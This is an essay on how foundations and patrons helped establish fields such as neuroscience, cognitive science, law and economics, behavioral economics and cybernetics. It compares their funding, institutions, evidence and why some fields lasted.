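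Most of the money came from government grants. The Neurosciences Research Foundation, a charity that began alongside the program in 1962, supplemented them.

*Francis Otto Schmitt*, a National Academy of Sciences memoir (Adelman and Smith, 2024), credits Schmitt with launching neuroscience through the NRP. Adelman was the program's managing editor from 1963, so he was not a neutral judge. The program gave scattered researchers regular contact, something to read and a name for what they had in common. In Mullins's terms, it turned them into a network. But its associates already had good jobs in other disciplines, and it could not offer younger researchers degrees or posts.

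### A society that almost anyone could join

On June 16, 1969, the 20 members of a Committee on Brain Sciences met in Washington and founded the Society for Neuroscience. According to the society's *Looking Back*, its first acting president, Ed Perl of the University of Utah, recalled pleas for an organization to improve the public image of research on the nervous system and "to enhance financial support for it".

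The NRP had chosen its associates, but the new society took any scientist in North America who had published research and was sincerely interested in working across disciplines. Members could sponsor colleagues and students. Dues were $15 a year, or $3 for students. According to the Society for Neuroscience's *Fostering a New Interdisciplinary Approach to Problems of Brain and Behavior, 1970-1974*, 500 people joined within six months, from fields as far apart as biochemistry and clinical psychology. Members had formed 25 local chapters by the first annual meeting in October 1971.

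The Society for Neuroscience's *Timeline* gives these figures for its growth:

| Year | Members | People at the annual meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 500 | No meeting yet |
| 1971 | 1,700 | First meeting |
| 1972 | 2,200 | 1,229 |
| 1979 | 6,351 | 5,932 |
| 1985 | 10,129 | 8,454 |
| 1990 | 17,524 | 13,626 |
| 1995 | 25,327 | 23,052 |

Attendance at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting peaked at 34,815 in 2005 and then settled at about 28,000 to 32,000 for a decade, according to the society's *The Annual Meeting, The "Hub" of SfN, Enters the Digital Age*. It has been lower since the Covid pandemic, with 22,359 people in 2024. The society's *SfN Council Renews Partnerships, Renames Committee* reports 21,093 for 2025, including 577 who took part only online. Membership was above 37,000 in the late 2010s but has also declined recently.

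The society's first 500 members joined so quickly that they must already have been studying the nervous system. Some of its early growth therefore came from existing researchers who adopted a new name, as happened in nanotechnology. But that can't explain growth that lasted more than thirty years. By 2025 students made up 43% of the members at the society's meeting, more than any other group, and the meeting's graduate school fair had 79 booths. Many of these students were training as neuroscientists from the start.

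### Sloan and the hexagon

Cognitive science also began with a feeling that several disciplines were working on parts of the same problem. In the 1940s most American experimental psychologists were behaviorists, who held that psychology should study only behavior because nobody can observe another person's thoughts. The psychologist George Miller was trained as a behaviorist but gradually changed his mind. In *The cognitive revolution* (Miller, 2003), he dates the conception of cognitive science to September 11, 1956, the second day of a symposium at MIT. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a computer program that proved theorems in logic, Noam Chomsky a mathematical theory of grammar, and Miller spoke about the limits of short-term memory. Miller left convinced that psychology, linguistics and computer simulation were "all pieces from a larger whole".

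In 1960 Miller and the psychologist Jerome Bruner opened a Center for Cognitive Studies at Harvard with a grant from the Carnegie Corporation, another foundation. Researchers elsewhere gave their work other names, such as "information-processing psychology" at Carnegie-Mellon.

Sloan became interested in 1976. It had just finished a program of support for neuroscience, which Miller calls highly successful, and two of its vice presidents, Steve White and Al Singer, wanted to connect the study of the brain with the study of the mind. They chose the name "cognitive science" for this next step. (Sloan later supported early behavioral economics as well.)

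The program might easily have become an AI program. Kenneth Klivington, a member of Sloan's staff, had talked to Marvin Minsky and others at MIT and was thinking of recommending that the foundation invest in AI. Miller told him that the money would be spent on computers, and that AI was only one part of a much larger movement. Sloan was sensitive at the time to criticism that it had become part of MIT's endowment, so it liked the idea of supporting more disciplines and universities.

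Miller named six disciplines, and considered psychology, linguistics and computer science central and neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy peripheral. Sloan assembled a committee from these fields to report on the state of cognitive science in 1978 and recommend what to do. It met once, in Kansas City. Each member knew their own discipline and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others. After hours of discussion, they grew unwilling to judge any field but their own. Each member summarized one discipline, and Miller and two other editors "patched together" the report.

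Its only figure, which became famous, showed the six disciplines at the corners of a hexagon, with a line between two disciplines wherever researchers were already using the tools of both. Psycholinguistics, for example, linked psychology and linguistics, and studies of how the brain evolved linked anthropology and neuroscience. Six disciplines can form 15 pairs, and in 1978 the committee found links in 11 of them.

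The hexagon represented the research fairly, but it showed a set of partnerships between disciplines rather than one science. A psycholinguist has to know psychology and linguistics, but can have a good career without learning any anthropology or neuroscience. The committee's own meeting had shown that few people knew more than two of the disciplines.

A second committee of experts reviewed the report and Sloan accepted it, though it remained unpublished. Sloan then gave several universities grants on the condition that they use the money to promote communication between disciplines. Seminars, colloquia and symposia flourished for several years in the early 1980s, and many scholars became familiar with work outside their own fields. But Miller regrets that Sloan "did not follow up this initiative".

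The journal *Cognitive Science* first appeared in 1977, before the report, and the Cognitive Science Society followed in 1979, so researchers had begun to organize themselves by the time Sloan's program was properly under way. *Cognitive science*, a survey of the field, lists the foundation's money alongside research centers, conferences and journals as the things that gave the field an institutional presence.

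### Did the disciplines merge?

Four decades after the report, Núñez, Allen and colleagues tested whether the six disciplines had become one (*What happened to cognitive science?*, 2019). They examined which disciplines the journal's authors worked in and which disciplines' research the journal was connected to through citations. They also examined the fields in which cognitive science faculty had earned their doctorates and the courses that students had to take.

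In a well-integrated field, authors would come from several disciplines and cite work from several disciplines. More and more of its teachers would hold doctorates in the field itself, and universities would teach roughly the same basic material. Núñez and colleagues found that psychology had largely absorbed cognitive science's research and that universities did not agree on what to teach. They concluded that the field had "failed to transition to a mature inter-disciplinary coherent field".

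The universities' disagreement was an old one. In 1993, fifteen years after Sloan's committee met, the basic shape of a degree was still under discussion. That year the National Science Foundation brought 18 people from colleges and universities to Washington to discuss undergraduate teaching in cognitive science. Their report, *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science* (Stillings 1993), surveys a sample of existing programs and recommends next steps.

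The publication measures are easier to question. A linguist and a computer scientist who work together will often publish in computational linguistics, which has its own conferences. One of the hexagon's lines stood for this kind of work, but it wouldn't appear in *Cognitive Science*. Psychology may dominate the journal partly because successful partnerships began publishing elsewhere while psychologists stayed. If so, the common field still didn't hold together, but Sloan's effort would look more useful.

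*Topics in Cognitive Science* published 11 commentaries on the article. Several argue that Núñez and colleagues set the wrong standard. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, rejects the idea that the field needs one cohesive theory. Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, also defends the field's variety. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, say the article's criteria miss the true nature of the field, which they consider thriving in research and education. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, accepts that the article describes important features of the field but thinks it is too early to call for the field's end.

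Goldstone (2019), in *Becoming cognitive science*, makes a stronger defense by naming the questions that hold the field together: what minds are, where they come from and how they work. Goldstone suggests that any agent with goals, including staying in existence, needs perception, memory, planning and similar abilities to pursue them, and that this is why these abilities tend to occur together. If so, it makes sense to study them in one field, but that doesn't show that the field's members have integrated their work.

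*Missing the Forest for the Trees* concedes the most, accepting that the account may be accurate for cognitive science as people defined it in the late 1970s. But it argues that the field is "alive and well" on a path its founders did not expect.

In *For the Sciences They Are A-Changin'*, Núñez and colleagues answered their critics by distinguishing a multidisciplinary effort, in which people from several disciplines work on related questions, from an interdisciplinary field, in which they share core concepts and training. They say cognitive science began as the first and never became the second. A field can produce a good deal of excellent research without making that change. Most of the critics seem to be defending the research, and their arguments do little to weaken the finding about curricula. Núñez and colleagues have the better case if a patron wanted a new discipline, but a patron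 who mainly wanted psychologists to talk to linguists would have more reason to agree with the critics.

Reformers have often proposed correcting the imbalance by recruiting more people from underrepresented disciplines. Goldrick, a linguist, expects this to leave the cause in place, which is that the field has too narrow an idea of how to study minds. By contrast, Max Coltheart argued that psychology is, and should be, central, in a 2023 special issue of the Rivista internazionale di filosofia e psicologia on the future of "cognitive science(s)".

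### Why neuroscience held together better

Comparing the two fields only by these results would be unfair. Meeting attendance measures a field's size, whereas Núñez and colleagues asked the harder question of how well cognitive science had integrated its disciplines. Neuroscientists can also be unfamiliar with each other's work. One attendee at the 2024 meeting, quoted in the Society for Neuroscience's *Annual Report FY 2025* (2025), said that researchers "get caught up in little bubbles of our peers". Neuroscience might do worse than expected on some of Núñez and colleagues' four measures, but it clearly has more of the ordinary parts of a field, for several possible reasons.

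Neuroscientists all study the same physical object, the brain. A chemist, an anatomist and a psychologist may disagree about which facts matter, but they can examine the same part of the same animal's brain, and one person's result limits what the others can claim. "Cognition" is a much looser subject. A linguist can study it through grammar, an anthropologist through culture and a computer scientist by writing a program that reasons, and they may never need each other's data. *Stabilizing cognition*, a study of the 1978 report, argues that cognitive scientists institutionalized the idea from the beginning in a way that let people put it into practice in different ways. That flexibility would have made it easy for six disciplines to join but given them little reason to change.

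Shared techniques explain less, because neuroscientists use everything from recordings of single cells to scans of the whole brain, and few of them can use every method. If anything, cognitive science started with more common ground, because many of its founders agreed that thinking was a kind of computation and that they could test theories by programming them. But they soon disagreed about what kind of computation it was. Abrahamsen and Bechtel, in *History and core themes*, describe early models that applied explicit rules to symbols, much as a grammar builds sentences. In the early 1980s other researchers returned to neural networks, which have no such rules, so the argument over the field's main theory began at about the same time as Sloan's seminars. Abrahamsen and Bechtel find few if any core characteristics that all cognitive scientists accept, beyond an interest in cognition and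 a willingness to cross disciplines.

Computer scientists also had less reason to stay in cognitive science. Early definitions of the field covered intelligence in machines and animals as well as people, but most of its research now concerns people. Someone who wanted to build a capable machine could get funding and a job in AI without explaining human memory.

The most important difference between the two fields was probably who could fund them after Sloan left. Governments have an obvious reason to study strokes, epilepsy and dementia, and NIH could pay for basic brain research as part of its duty to improve health. Neuroscientists therefore still had a much larger funder when Sloan stopped supporting them. No funder had a comparable duty to understand the mind as a whole when Sloan left cognitive science, and the National Science Foundation was still planning an initiative for the field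 in 1991.

Neuroscience is also vulnerable because so much of its funding comes from NIH. In 2025 the Trump administration froze or canceled many research grants and proposed cutting NIH's budget for the following year by more than 40%. A Senate committee voted for a $400 million increase instead. The Society for Neuroscience's *Storms and Strength at Neuroscience 2025* describes members who had lost grants and training programs or faced hiring freezes. The society, which is the field's main institution, could survive the loss of any one funder, though many laboratories might not. In the 2025 fiscal year it took in $28.3 million, with 54% coming from the annual meeting, 24% from its journals, 15% from dues and only 1% from federal grants.

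Departments and graduate programs also helped neuroscience, though they are partly a result of its success, because universities find it easier to create posts in a subject whose researchers can win large grants. By 1975 neuroscience had a successful society but was still developing its own identity, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Disciplinary Consolidation, the Mid-1970s to the Early 1980s*, which compares the work that followed to the creation of medical specialties in the early twentieth century. A young cognitive scientist, meanwhile, would often have needed a job in a psychology or linguistics department, and would therefore have had to produce work that psychologists or linguists valued. A few years of seminars could not solve this career problem, which Ben-David and Collins described.

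Sloan could have done some things differently. Schmitt's program held six sessions a year for many years, whereas the committee that planned cognitive science met once and gave up on judging each other's fields. A longer program might have trained more people in several disciplines at once, or paid universities to agree on a core curriculum. But it would still have needed someone to take over the funding, while Schmitt could rely largely on government grants from the beginning.

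### What Sloan's money left behind

Miller came to prefer the plural, "the cognitive sciences", and some other veterans of the program question whether it succeeded. Miller still thought it had a lasting effect. By 2003 he believed that the 11 links in the hexagon had grown much stronger, and that there was respectable research on the four missing ones too. Sloan wasn't responsible for all of this, since the 11 links existed before its grants, but the grants paid for the kind of contact that would strengthen them.

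The most lasting result came from one of the smaller grants, which allowed Michael Gazzaniga, then at Cornell's medical school, to start what became cognitive neuroscience. This field combines the methods of psychology and brain research to find out how the brain produces thought. White and Singer had wanted something close to this in 1976, before Miller persuaded the foundation to include four other disciplines.

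Another funder, the James S. McDonnell Foundation, then took up the subject. In an article published by the Association for Psychological Science, a former president of the foundation recalls taking office in 1986 and asking Miller to help with a program in cognitive neuroscience. Miller chaired the first planning meeting, which Gazzaniga and the brain-imaging researcher Marcus Raichle attended. The group advised the foundation to fund a summer institute.

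McDonnell and the Pew Charitable Trusts later put up $12 million between them. More than a dozen universities competed for the main awards, which gave six institutions $1.2 million each over three years, Pennisi reported at the time in *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience*. New brain scanners would probably have brought psychologists and neuroscientists together eventually without any of these foundations. But Sloan had supported Gazzaniga when the subject barely existed, and its program had helped form the group that McDonnell could ask for advice.

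## How did foundations bring economics into law and psychology into economics?

Sloan's cognitive science program tried to join six disciplines. Other programs each tried to change how members of one established discipline worked. From the 1970s, conservative foundations and large companies paid to teach economics to American law professors and judges. From the 1980s, Sloan and the Russell Sage Foundation paid a few economists to use findings from psychology.

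Both efforts succeeded academically, and for modest sums. The patrons mostly trained people who already had jobs in the discipline or soon would. But a discipline can accept ideas that are wrong, and some of the ideas have held up poorly.

### From Chicago to the elite law schools

Law and economics uses economic reasoning to explain and judge legal rules. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) gives the example of negligence. On the economic view, people should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected loss from an accident, which is the probability of the accident times the loss it would cause. If a $100 fence would prevent a 1-in-50 chance of a $10,000 injury, the expected loss is $200, so a landowner who doesn't build the fence is negligent.

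Law and economics began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. The Volker Fund paid to bring Aaron Director, one of the field's founders, to Chicago under an arrangement made by the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek. This account comes from Steven Teles's 2008 history of the conservative legal movement, which Muehlhauser summarizes. The early scholars found plenty of easy work. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, joked that he got tenure for pointing out to bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. He also recalled articles that a major law review accepted four days after he had the idea for them.

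Henry Manne did much of the organizing. He raised money for seminars lasting several weeks that taught economics to law professors, and in 1974 he opened the first research center for law and economics, at the University of Miami. The center later moved to Emory and then to George Mason University. He also ran a fellowship that paid economics students to take a law degree. Of its 33 Olin fellows, 16 got academic jobs, mostly in law schools. That is a lot for a young subject, though some of them might have become professors anyway.

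The fellows were named for the John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative patron that began in the early 1980s to pay for programs, and sometimes whole centers, at the most prestigious law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had law and economics, other schools felt they had to keep up. Between 1986 and 1989, Olin programs followed at Penn, Stanford, Berkeley, Virginia, Columbia, Duke, Georgetown and Toronto. Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to law and economics from 1985 to 1989. If that is close to the full amount, they gave less than $1 million a year. Teles calls law and economics the most successful intellectual movement in law of the previous thirty years, judged by how many law professors had taken it up.

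### Two weeks of economics for judges

Manne's most controversial program was a two-week economics course for federal judges, which ran from 1976 to 1998. The organizers paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. The classes were demanding and covered prices, property rights, contracts, regulation and some statistics. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas.

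Few patrons' training programs have had such a thorough test. Ash and colleagues matched the attendance records to about 200,000 decisions by federal appeals courts between 1970 and 2005, and to about a million criminal sentences in the trial courts from 1992 onward. They couldn't simply compare judges who attended with judges who never did, because the two groups had differed beforehand. They therefore compared attenders with one another, using the fact that they went in different years. In simplified form, the calculation is:

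outcome = judge's usual level + level for that court and year + *γ* × (1 after attending, 0 before) + other influences

The first term removes lasting differences between judges, such as their politics. The second removes anything that affected a whole court at once. What remains, *γ*, is the average change after the course. Suppose one judge attended in 1979 and a colleague on the same court in 1983. If only the first began to vote differently in 1980, the course is a likely reason. Courts mostly assign cases at random, so the two judges should have been getting similar kinds of cases. The year of attendance was also partly luck, because until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places and admitted whoever applied first.

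To measure economic language, the researchers used software that learns which words tend to appear in similar contexts. It scored each opinion by how close its wording was to terms such as "externalities" and "transaction costs". Their main results are these:

| Outcome | Change after the course | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals court opinions | Up about 0.3 standard deviations within a few years | Faded in the long run |
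| Votes against labor agencies and the Environmental Protection Agency | Up 16–17 percentage points | Judges may already have been moving this way |
| Sending a convicted defendant to prison | Up about 6 percentage points | Clear for only about two years |
| Length of sentence | Up about 20% | Depends more on the method of analysis |
| Antitrust rulings | No clear change | Only about 100 cases |

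The result on regulation matters most for policy, but in three of the four main versions of the analysis, judges were already turning against the agencies in the years before they took the course. Some may have signed up because their views were changing. When Ash and colleagues allowed each judge to have a separate trend over time, the earlier drift disappeared and the effect of the course remained, but they accept that they can't fully rule out this explanation. The effect disappears when the analysis gives more weight to courts and years with more cases.

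The sentencing results are weak evidence that the judges were listening to the lectures. The chance of prison rose by 8 percentage points for crimes not involving drugs and by 4 for drug crimes, though the smaller rise could be random variation. The difference may reflect the lectures of the economist Milton Friedman, who wanted to legalize drugs and usually opened with that subject. But sentencing rules may also have left judges less room to be harsher on drug crimes.

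In an earlier version, Ash and colleagues also reported that trained judges favored laxer antitrust enforcement, but most of the final estimates are too uncertain to show this. The program's total effect on appeals courts can still be roughly calculated. Their lowest estimate is that the course made a judge 5 percentage points more likely to vote conservatively in an economic case. About 40% of appeals judges attended, so the average vote would have shifted by 0.05 × 0.4, or 2 points. Conservative voting rose by about 20 points between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, so the course might account for a tenth of the rise. This calculation assumes that the effect lasted, and the underlying data cover only 5% of cases, but even half as much would be a large effect for a two-week course.

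### Donors with an interest in the rulings

The judges' program had donors who cared about how courts would rule. Manne told Teles that he had "related it heavily to antitrust" when he wrote to eleven major corporations asking for $10,000 each, and all eleven soon paid.

Manne protected the program's academic standing in several ways. The organizers invited every federal judge, partly because he expected people to accuse him of recruiting only those his donors wanted to reach. The lecturers were eminent, included liberals such as Paul Samuelson, and taught ordinary economics. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents also attended, and many praised the program. Ginsburg wrote that the instruction was "far more intense than the Florida sun".

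The course was less politically balanced than its list of lecturers suggests. George Priest, who often taught on it, said Manne kept the liberal economists to subjects far from the ones they knew best, and that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous." Henry Butler, a former director, recalled that Samuelson usually talked about personal investing, and that Orley Ashenfelter showed how to predict the price of wine from the weather. Critics can also point out that nearly every clear effect of the course was in a conservative direction.

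Defenders answer that the course made judges better at their work. Their best evidence is a 2011 study by Michael Baye and Joshua Wright, who found that parties were less likely to appeal a trained judge's antitrust decisions. Fewer appeals could mean that the judges reasoned more clearly, or that the losing side saw less chance of winning an appeal. Ash and colleagues found that later judges did not cite trained judges' opinions any more often. There is fairly good evidence that the course changed how judges ruled, but little that it improved their rulings.

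Ash and colleagues also suggest why the academic standing was so useful to the donors. A judge who thinks an economist would report whatever result an analysis produced can reasonably trust it, even knowing which result the sponsor wants. A sponsor who expects economic analysis to usually favor business therefore benefits from paying for honest teaching. If this is right, critics who accuse the lecturers of dishonesty would have a stronger case if they objected that donors chose what almost half the federal judiciary would study for two weeks, however honestly it was taught.

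The Ford Foundation paid for ideas in law before conservatives did. Muehlhauser reports that it began spending large sums in the 1950s on liberal-leaning legal organizations and on programs at leading law schools. Conservative donors at first copied the wrong part of this, setting up regional public-interest law firms that depended on local businessmen. Those businessmen dropped their free-market principles whenever a government measure helped their own companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation, another conservative patron, that urged donors to rely less on business and compete over ideas in the universities. Many took the advice. Law and economics was already working this way, which may be why it succeeded earlier than the rest of the conservative legal movement.

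### Eric Wanner and the willing economists

Economists have usually assumed that people have consistent preferences and choose the best option open to them. Behavioral economists use psychology to make these assumptions more realistic. Their most influential starting point was prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases.

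Eric Wanner, a psychologist who joined the Sloan Foundation in 1982, was the program officer who took this up. He met Kahneman and Tversky for a drink at a cognitive science conference and asked how a foundation could bring psychology and economics together. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, Kahneman replied that this was not a project on which one could "spend a lot of money honestly". He said there was no point in supporting psychologists who wanted to influence economics, and that Wanner should instead find economists who were willing to listen.

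Richard Thaler was one of the few. An early grant paid for him to spend 1983–84 with Kahneman in Vancouver, and he later said the field "really crystallized" in his mind there. Accounts differ on whether Sloan or Russell Sage made the grant.

Sloan's behavioral economics program began in 1984. *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications* (Svorenčík and Truc, 2022) reports that it was meant to support two approaches. The older one came from Herbert Simon, the AI pioneer, who wanted to replace the assumption that people find the best option with a theory of how they actually decide. The newer one documented how people depart from the standard model and then adjusted the model. By 1985 the newer approach dominated. Simon complained to Wanner in a letter that economists preferred "armchair model building" to the evidence he and others had already collected.

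Wanner became president of Russell Sage in 1986 and continued the program there. In *A sense of mission*, Heukelom (2012) considers the money modest and thinks the two foundations contributed mainly by giving a small group the feeling that it was changing economics, and by supporting it until it succeeded. *Behavioral economics*, a collection of notes and quotations on the field's history, includes Heukelom's view that Wanner was following the example of Warren Weaver. It also describes how carefully Wanner balanced economists and psychologists among the advisers and grantees, so that neither side felt the other was in charge.

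The group needed some encouragement. At a 1985 conference in Chicago, several finance economists attacked its work so harshly that Wanner remembered their papers as attempts to "laugh it out of existence".

### The summer camps

In its first eight years the Russell Sage program made 60 research awards and brought in visiting scholars. In 1992 Wanner handed much of this work to the researchers. The foundation set up a Behavioral Economics Roundtable, whose first ten members included Kahneman, Tversky, Thaler and the economists George Akerlof and Thomas Schelling. The members had $100,000 a year to spend more or less as they liked.

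They decided to spend it on young people. Some went to small grants: the foundation lists a behavioral economics award of $14,290 in July 1995 and another of $5,000 a year later. The best-known result was a two-week summer school, Kahneman's idea, which first met in 1994. It took about 30 advanced graduate students and junior faculty every other year. It had met thirteen times by 2018, so roughly 400 people had attended.

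The alumni included David Laibson and Sendhil Mullainathan, who became professors at Harvard, and Terrance Odean, who went to Berkeley. Most universities did not teach the subject in the 1990s. The National Academies' *Behavioral Economics* (2023) lists the camps alongside new evidence from real markets as a reason for the field's success. Thaler thinks the research of camp graduates was mainly responsible for turning behavioral economics from a "quirky cult activity" into part of the mainstream.

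By about 2011 Russell Sage had spent $8.3 million on behavioral economics, or roughly $330,000 a year. Colin Camerer, an economist at Caltech, called it the best investment in social science any foundation had ever made, "dollar for dollar". Camerer and Thaler helped run the first camp, which is a reason to discount their praise a little. The camps also chose from some of the best graduate students in the world, many of whom would have had good careers anyway. The camps' most likely effect was to make these students more willing to risk their careers on an unfashionable subject, and to introduce them to others doing the same.

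### Why insiders listened

Earlier attempts to bring psychology into economics mostly failed, which gives behavioral economics something close to a control group. Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" for the limits on people's ability to work out the best choice. His group had money from the Ford Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, and prestige from his 1978 Nobel prize in economics, but most economists ignored him. George Katona, who ran consumer surveys at the University of Michigan, had little more influence on the discipline.

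The older school built its own institutions. It had a specialist journal, the *Journal of Behavioral Economics*, from 1972 and a society from 1982, but the society was inactive for four years from 1988. Kahneman and Thaler never published in that journal, and they and their colleagues aimed for the journals that all economists read. Kahneman and Tversky spent about three years polishing their prospect theory paper, which included the formal mathematics economists expected, and published it in *Econometrica*. Kahneman believed that the same paper would have had little effect on economics if it had appeared in a psychology journal.

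They also had a better argument than Simon's. Economists could accept his point that people make mistakes and still keep their models, because random mistakes cancel out. If half of savers save $100 too much and half save $100 too little, a model that ignores the errors still gets the average right. Kahneman and Tversky showed that many mistakes go in the same direction, so such a model gets the average wrong too. They also kept the standard theory as an account of how people *should* choose, which made their findings easier for economists to accept. So it is hard to say how much of the difference came from Wanner's program, the choice of journals or the theory itself.

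Insiders could also judge the lawyers' results easily. A law professor could disagree with Chicago's politics and still see that Baird was right about the value of money in a bankruptcy. Both patrons started near the top of the profession, Olin at Chicago, Yale and Harvard, and Russell Sage among the strongest graduate students. Young academics watch what the leading departments hire for, so acceptance there spread to places that had never had a grant.

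Law schools let economists in fairly directly, but psychologists needed an economist to speak for them. Prestige probably explains the difference, since lawyers considered economics more rigorous than their own field, while economists did not think that of psychology. Thaler was therefore unusually valuable to Wanner, because he could present psychological findings to economists as a fellow economist.

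### Accepted ideas that turned out weaker

In the 2000s behavioral economists began to apply their work to public policy, often through "nudges". These are small changes in how choices are presented, such as a reminder letter or a pension plan that enrolls workers unless they opt out. Svorenčík and Truc note that many controversies followed, including some about the evidence.

One was about how well nudges work. In 2022 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared trials in academic journals with 126 trials by two American organizations that test nudges for governments. The nudges in the journals raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the government trials, which covered 23 million people. Much of the gap seems to exist because journals rarely printed disappointing results. That year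 another team reanalyzed a large collection of published nudge studies and, after correcting for this, found little or no average effect.

There was also fraud. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people are more honest on a form if they sign it at the top, before filling it in. In 2021 other researchers showed that someone had fabricated the data in one of its experiments, and the journal retracted the paper.

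None of this refutes prospect theory, which has separate evidence. But by then the field had Nobel prizes, a network of professors at leading universities and advisers in several governments, and outsiders could learn very little from these about whether a particular effect was real. The camps and small grants were good at producing research that economists would accept. Finding out which results would hold up took large trials and people willing to recheck old data, and a patron would have to fund that work separately.

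Law and economics had a slower version of the same problem. Its early scholars taught that severe punishment can make up for a low chance of catching the criminal. Later research suggests that swift and certain punishment may deter crime more than severity does. A judge's ruling stays in force and binds other courts even if economists later revise the theory behind it. By 2005, appeals judges who had taken Manne's course had written the main opinion in 28,720 cases, and later appeals decisions had cited those opinions more than 300,000 times.

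## Why did cybernetics and Ford's behavioral sciences program not last?

The Russell Sage Foundation spent about $330,000 a year on behavioral economics and helped change a discipline. In the 1950s the Ford Foundation spent more than ten times as much a year, even before adjusting for inflation, on what it called the behavioral sciences, but closed the program after six years. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, began in the 1940s with some of the most admired scientists in America, but was fading there by the end of the 1960s.

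Both efforts left ideas and methods in older disciplines, but neither created many jobs for people trained in the new subject. So when the money or enthusiasm ran out, most people involved kept working in the departments that already employed them.

### The Macy conferences

The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought that machines and living things both use feedback loops, in which information about the result of one action guides the next. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target, and turns the heating on or off, which changes the next measurement. Someone reaching for a glass similarly watches their hand and corrects its path. If Wiener was right, an engineer could learn about animals by building machines, and a biologist could help design those machines.

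The Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation hosted ten conferences on these ideas between 1946 and 1953, all but one in New York (University of Illinois Archives, *The Cybernetics "Thought Collective"*). The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired them, and their first title was "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems" (Umpleby, 2008, *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*). After Wiener's book *Cybernetics* came out in 1948, Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who had just arrived from Austria, suggested adding its title to the name of the conferences.

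The group's participants included the mathematician John von Neumann, the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, and the psychologist Kurt Lewin, according to the publisher's synopsis of Steve Heims's history of the group on the bookseller Blackwell's website. They discussed insanity, vision, language, whether the brain is a digital machine, and how to make wise decisions. Mostly the same people came each time, so they could gradually learn each other's vocabulary.

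The cybernetics conferences mostly produced conversation, and only the last five have written proceedings. The members already had good posts in their own disciplines. Francis Schmitt's neuroscience meetings had the same weakness, but neuroscientists soon had steady federal money and a society that admitted students. Cybernetics didn't get a society until 1964, eleven years after the last conference, and never had a comparable funder.

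### Why cybernetics faded

Ronald Kline's 2015 history, *The Cybernetics Moment*, describes cybernetics as too many things at once: a research field, a philosophy, a theory of automation, a buzzword and a fad. David Auerbach's review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, compares cybernetics with information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the same year that Wiener's book appeared.

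Shannon defined the amount of information in a source of messages as the uncertainty that a message removes:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible message, and the sum covers all of them. A fair coin toss carries one bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time carries about 0.47 bits, because the result is usually no surprise. The formula doesn't depend on what heads or tails mean, so an engineer could apply it to any signal and work out how far it could be compressed. Information theory became an ordinary part of engineering, but Wiener's larger idea, of organisms that use information to deal with their surroundings, has proved hard to formulate exactly. The American Society for Cybernetics concedes that the field's many versions are hard to describe as a coherent whole.

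The breadth of cybernetics helped it at first. A review of Kline's book in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) reports that funders in the 1950s favored grant proposals that mentioned cybernetics. By 1964 many people thought the word was overused, and attempts to apply cybernetics in biology and sociology had disappointed. Wiener had little respect for how social scientists used his ideas. In 1964 the Central Intelligence Agency helped set up the American Society for Cybernetics because it feared that the Soviet Union was ahead.

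Hype can't be the whole explanation, though, because artificial intelligence was at least as badly oversold and survived. Unlike cybernetics, AI had a few large university laboratories with military contracts and graduate students. Wiener, the most famous cybernetician, refused military money on principle after the war. Others in the field accepted it, but he was not going to ask the military, the richest patron in computing, to fund a center.

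Personal quarrels also did some damage. Nicholas Mullins thought a new group needed an intellectual leader and an organizer. Wiener and McCulloch best fitted those roles, but they stopped working together when Wiener broke off relations in the early 1950s. Wiener also turned away a possible ally, Herbert Simon, who was interested in cybernetics. In a 1954 letter that Kline found, Wiener bluntly dismissed economic work by Simon and a colleague. Within two years Simon was one of the founders of AI. John McCarthy, who chose the name "artificial intelligence" for the Dartmouth meeting, later wrote that he had wanted to escape any association with cybernetics.

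Kline doubts that anyone set out to replace cybernetics. In his account, its leading figures died and a younger generation was less sympathetic to it. One would expect roughly this of a subject with few students of its own. In the 1960s, a young engineer could write a thesis on computers, get a grant and find a job in a new computer science department, but few universities offered anything similar in cybernetics.

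Von Foerster founded the Biological Computer Laboratory in 1957 or 1958 as a division of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department, according to *A Brief History of the BCL*. It ran until 1975 on 25 different grants, as Hutchinson reports in *“Nerve center” of the cybernetic world*. By then von Foerster's group was studying cognition in a way that depended on philosophy and neurophysiology. *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch* notes that most American funders found this unfamiliar and had plenty of useful computer projects to support instead. The Mansfield Amendment then restricted military research money. The laboratory closed after von Foerster retired.

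American cybernetics had been shrinking for several years before von Foerster's laboratory closed, so the closure seems more a result of the field's weakness than a cause of it, though some accounts treat it as the field's end. The laboratory depended on von Foerster's ability to win each new grant, whereas an established department would have hired a new professor when he left.

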